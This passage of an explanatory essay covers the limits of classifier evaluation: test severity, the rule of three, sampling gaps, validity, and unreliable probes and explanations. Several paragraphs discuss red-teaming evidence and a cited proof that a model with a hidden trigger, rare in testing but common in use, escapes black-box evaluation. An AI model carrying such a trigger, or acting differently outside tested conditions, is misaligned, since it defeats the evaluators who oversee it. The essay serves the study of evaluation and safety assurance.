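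An evaluator can use the known-rule classifiers to roughly estimate severity. Suppose 19 of 20 concept controls pass a cell and only one of 20 position controls does. If the classifier under test resembles the controls, a pass multiplies the odds that it uses shape rather than position by 0.95/0.05, or 19. An evaluator who thought the two rules equally likely beforehand should now be about 95% confident in shape over position. In a milder cell, where 16 of the 20 position controls also pass, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.19 and the confidence is 54%. Ten such cells would not add much, because a position control that passes one will probably pass the others.

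*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from a model. If a method succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones, one failed attempt lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it succeeds 90% of the time on both, a failed attempt provides no evidence. The success rate on unsafe models therefore isn't enough to determine how informative the method is.

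These odds compare only the rules the evaluator has named. A pass is stronger evidence if the suite would have caught more of the plausible rival rules, and the evaluator needs information from outside the suite to judge which rivals are plausible. Gardiner and Zaharatos (2022), in *The Safe, the Sensitive, and the Severely Tested*, combine severity with relevant alternatives, the ways of being wrong that evidence has to rule out. For a classifier, the relevant alternatives are mostly features that predict the label in the training data and that similar classifiers are known to have learned. A suite that rules out three of these is better than one that rules out 50 rules nobody had reason to suspect.

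### The rule of three

A cell without errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a classifier labels n pictures without a mistake, its error rate on such pictures is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 300 pictures, that limit is about 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A single mistake would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.

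When no patient in a medical trial experienced a side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. A classifier's evaluator should likewise ask how thoroughly the labels were checked for errors, because a case counts as correct when the classifier and the labeller make the same mistake.

The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, but each subgroup has its own, smaller n. Suppose a suite has 20 cells of 100 cases and the classifier makes no errors. The limit is 0.15% for the whole suite and 3% for any one cell. To be 95% confident that all 20 cell limits hold at once, the evaluator has to raise each one to about 6%.

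Cases that resemble one another weaken the bound further. In the earlier example, 4,000 cases from four sources gave about as much information as 79 independent ones, so the bound for new sources would be roughly 4% instead of 0.08%.

Measuring rare failures takes very large tests. Kaur calculates how much 520 harmless responses in a row would help distinguish a harmful output rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. That result would multiply the odds in favour of 0.1% by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would be strong evidence for 0.5%.

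### Why the bound stops at the conditions sampled

The calculation treats the test cases as random draws from the cases the classifier will meet. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. Suppose snow appears in 0.1% of test cases and the car's classifier always fails in it. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 test cases include no snow, and the evaluator would then report an error rate below 0.3%. The error rate would be 50% for a driver who meets snow on half of all trips. If the test data exclude snow altogether, adding more cases will not reveal the problem.

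*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows the importance of including each condition. Its warning system for robots was supposed to miss about 5% of unsafe runs. When the data used to build it included runs from both halves of a room, the miss rate stayed near 5% even after the proportion from each half changed. When the data left out one half, the miss rate rose as more runs began there.

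More sophisticated bounds have the same limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next case will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. It builds on a classic method for estimating the share of animals that belong to undiscovered species, which divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If three kinds of failure each occur exactly once in 1,000 test cases, the estimated chance of a new kind is 0.3%.

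The rule of three assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of cases in advance, whereas the new bound remains valid if a developer checks it after every case and stops when it is low enough. But the new bound requires independent draws from the conditions of use, or from conditions that differ from them in a known way. A suite of deliberately unusual cells is not drawn this way. Its error rates describe those cells, and to combine them into a forecast, an evaluator must know how common each cell's conditions will be.

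### Other causes of a failure

A failure also has several possible explanations. The table lists the main ones, with a test for each.

| Possible cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs have lost information | Figures too small for anyone to tell a star from a moon | Estimate the best achievable score, or run a concept control |
| The labels have changed meaning | A hospital that counts "possible pneumonia" as positive | Relabel a sample using the written definition, and score it again |
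| The scores have moved past the threshold | A new scanner that raises every score | Check AUROC within the cell, and reset the threshold on separate examples |
| The classifier applies the concept only within a familiar range | A shape rule that breaks down on very large figures | Keep the large figures, but make the proxy point to the right label |
| The classifier uses a proxy | A position rule | Reverse the proxy, but keep everything else as in training |

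A change in the labels' meaning is easy to miss because the inputs may look the same as they did in training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that familiar-looking inputs don't guarantee familiar conditions for prediction. An OOD detector, which checks only the inputs, would not flag the change.

The test for a familiar range works because relying on a proxy and struggling with unfamiliar inputs produce different results. Suppose a classifier fails on very large figures in random positions. If accuracy recovers when the evaluator moves the figures back to their original corners, the classifier was relying on position. If the classifier still fails, size is at least part of the problem.

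Passing the threshold test doesn't clear a classifier of using a proxy, since the variance rule from the sine-wave example can pass it too.

Giving the cell to people who know the concept's definition also helps, since a test can fail someone who plainly has the ability being tested. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, describe a contest based on the Turing test, in which judges try to tell people from machines by their written conversation. The judges mistook one person for a machine because she or he wrote long, well-informed paragraphs.

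Matched pairs can distinguish a classifier that uses a proxy from one that guesses. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, suggest counting an answer as correct only if the classifier also gets an edited version of the case right. Suppose one picture in each pair shows a star and the other shows a moon in the same place. A classifier that relies on position gives both pictures the same label, so it gets half the pictures right but never both in a pair. One that guesses at random also gets half the pictures right on average, but it gets both right in a quarter of the pairs.

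### Internal and external validity

Elangovan and colleagues borrow a distinction from clinical research that helps sort these causes. A trial has internal validity if the treatment caused the result, rather than some other difference between the groups. It has external validity if the result also holds in the wider population. External validity requires internal validity, since the trial must first establish the result.

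Two examples of classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative show the difference between learning a proxy and learning a concept incompletely. In the first, half the training emails come from a company with good customer service, and these all contain the marker "FROM-ORG-A". A network that uses the marker scores over 90%, while a simpler model that uses words such as "great" scores 75%. The conclusion that the network is better at judging sentiment lacks internal validity. In the second, a classifier has correctly learned that words such as "good" are positive, but "heartwarming" wasn't in its training data. Its original result was sound but didn't carry over to new vocabulary. More varied training text might fix the second classifier, but the first needs data in which the marker doesn't predict the label.

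Researchers often attribute both kinds of failure to the test data being "out of distribution". Elangovan and colleagues argue that this explains little, because the term is defined so loosely that almost any text can qualify. In a case study, they trained the language model BioBERT to find reports of one protein modifying another. On the original test set, 62.5% of its positive predictions were correct. When experts checked 30 of its confident positive predictions on new abstracts, only six were correct.

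To look for an internal cause, the researchers trained a simple model to imitate BioBERT using only word counts and surface patterns, such as the distance between the protein names. The imitation scored 0.73 against BioBERT's answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same kind of model scored only 0.55 when trained to predict the true labels. This suggests that BioBERT relied on the surface patterns more than the task required. But the researchers had chosen the patterns by studying BioBERT's predictions on the same task, which made high agreement more likely. They also say that agreement doesn't prove a cause, and that a simple model can detect only patterns that somebody has thought of.

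A test suite is also an experiment, so its results can have problems of internal or external validity. If the concept control fails a cell, that cell has an internal validity problem. Even if the suite clearly shows that a classifier ignores position in computer-drawn pictures, the result may not hold for photographs, which is an external validity problem.

### Is behaviour enough?

Researchers disagree about whether behavioural testing can ever show that a classifier has learned a concept. Some think it can if the tests are broad enough. Elangovan and colleagues call good test sets a pragmatic way to understand a model without access to its workings. Sugawara and Tsugita also prefer behavioural tests, because observers can agree on what happened, but they don't rule out internal tests with equally objective criteria.

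It is hard to know when the tests are broad enough. The lie-detecting probe on Gemma 4 passed three tests and failed a fourth, so it would have looked sound to anyone who ran only the first three.

Srivastava argues that for some models, no feasible test suite is broad enough. The paper considers a model with a hidden trigger that is rare in testing but common in use. It proves that evaluators who see only the model's outputs can't reliably estimate the risk unless their tests have a good chance of hitting the trigger, even if they choose each test based on the model's earlier answers. Srivastava concludes that worst-case assurance requires other safeguards, such as constraining the model's design, inspecting its internal workings, and monitoring it after release.

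These are worst-case results, so they don't show that ordinary classifiers contain such triggers. Srivastava also proves that an evaluator with access to the classifier's internals can estimate the risk, but the proof assumes that the evaluator has a probe that detects the trigger better than chance and is allowed to use samples from deployment. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious way to train that probe.

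#### Explanations shown to people

Adebayo and colleagues directly tested how well explanations work when people don't suspect a proxy. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a proxy. Depending on the group, participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, which highlights influential pixels; TCAV, which measures the influence of a feature that the user has named; or influence functions, which list the training examples that mattered most. The table shows the median answers.

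| Shown to participants | Normal classifier, no warning | Proxy classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Proxy classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led participants to reject the classifier that used the proxy, and only with a warning. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV still helped somewhat, lowering the median rating for that classifier from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and influence functions produced the same median for the normal classifier.

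*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanation methods may be able to detect unsuspected proxies. If so, explanations may contain information that people overlook. An evaluator would still need to show that a person or program can extract it.

#### Probes that use more than the concept

Probes have a different weakness. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use other features even when the concept's own features classify every training example perfectly.

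The reason is that common training methods favor the widest margin, meaning the largest distance between the dividing line and the closest examples, and using another feature can widen it. Suppose each example has two features, written as (concept, other), with positives at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and negatives at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the concept feature alone labels every example correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two features also labels every example correctly, but its margin is √2, or about 1.41. Training for the widest margin therefore gives both features equal weight.

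The probe and the concept rule disagree when the concept is weak and the other feature has the opposite sign. For example, a new positive at (0.5, −1) sums to −0.5, so the probe classifies it as negative, while the concept feature alone would classify it correctly. The training data included examples on which the features disagreed, but only where the concept was strong. Kumar and colleagues' result depends on the other feature agreeing with the label on the examples closest to the concept rule's dividing line. A probe's training data should therefore include examples near that line on which the other feature disagrees with the label.

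Internal evidence thus needs the same scrutiny as behavioural evidence. An explanation method that finds no proxy provides evidence of its absence only if the method would probably have detected one. An evaluator can check this by testing the method on classifiers whose rules are known. At present, explanations are more dependable for identifying possible proxies, such as the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, than for ruling proxies out.

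#### Reliable behaviour over a stated range

A third position is that "the classifier has the concept" means only that it behaves reliably over a stated range. Sugawara and Tsugita come close to this when they propose that a system understands language under condition c if its test results under c make an average observer confident enough that it does. The condition specifies, for example, the skill, the data source and the intended application. They present this as an account of when people are justified in attributing understanding, and avoid saying what understanding is.

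This makes claims much easier to check, and it is enough for a user who will stay within the range. If all future figures are white, it doesn't matter in practice whether the classifier would go by position for red ones. But on this account, a classifier that follows either rule has the concept, although only one of the rules will work if red figures appear. Anyone who expects conditions to change still has a reason to ask which rule the classifier learned, and the most direct way to find out is to add a test cell with red figures.

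### Wording the claim

"The classifier has learned shape" claims more than any suite can show, and "the classifier scored 100%" leaves out why the score matters. A useful claim names the rivals that would have failed, the conditions that the test covered and the plausible rivals that remain. After a failure, it should also list the alternative causes that the evaluator checked. For a pass by the stars-and-moons classifier, it might read:

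This trained classifier made no errors on 300 new pictures with swapped corners and equal areas. A position rule would have scored 0% on them and a white-pixel rule 50%, so the result rules out both. For white, upright figures from the same generator, between 20 and 60 pixels wide and arranged in the same way, the error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The suite contained no coloured, rotated or hand-drawn figures. The classifier may still be counting sharp corners instead of recognising the whole shape, and it may give position a small weight that would matter only when the shape is hard to see. Other copies trained in the same way may behave differently.
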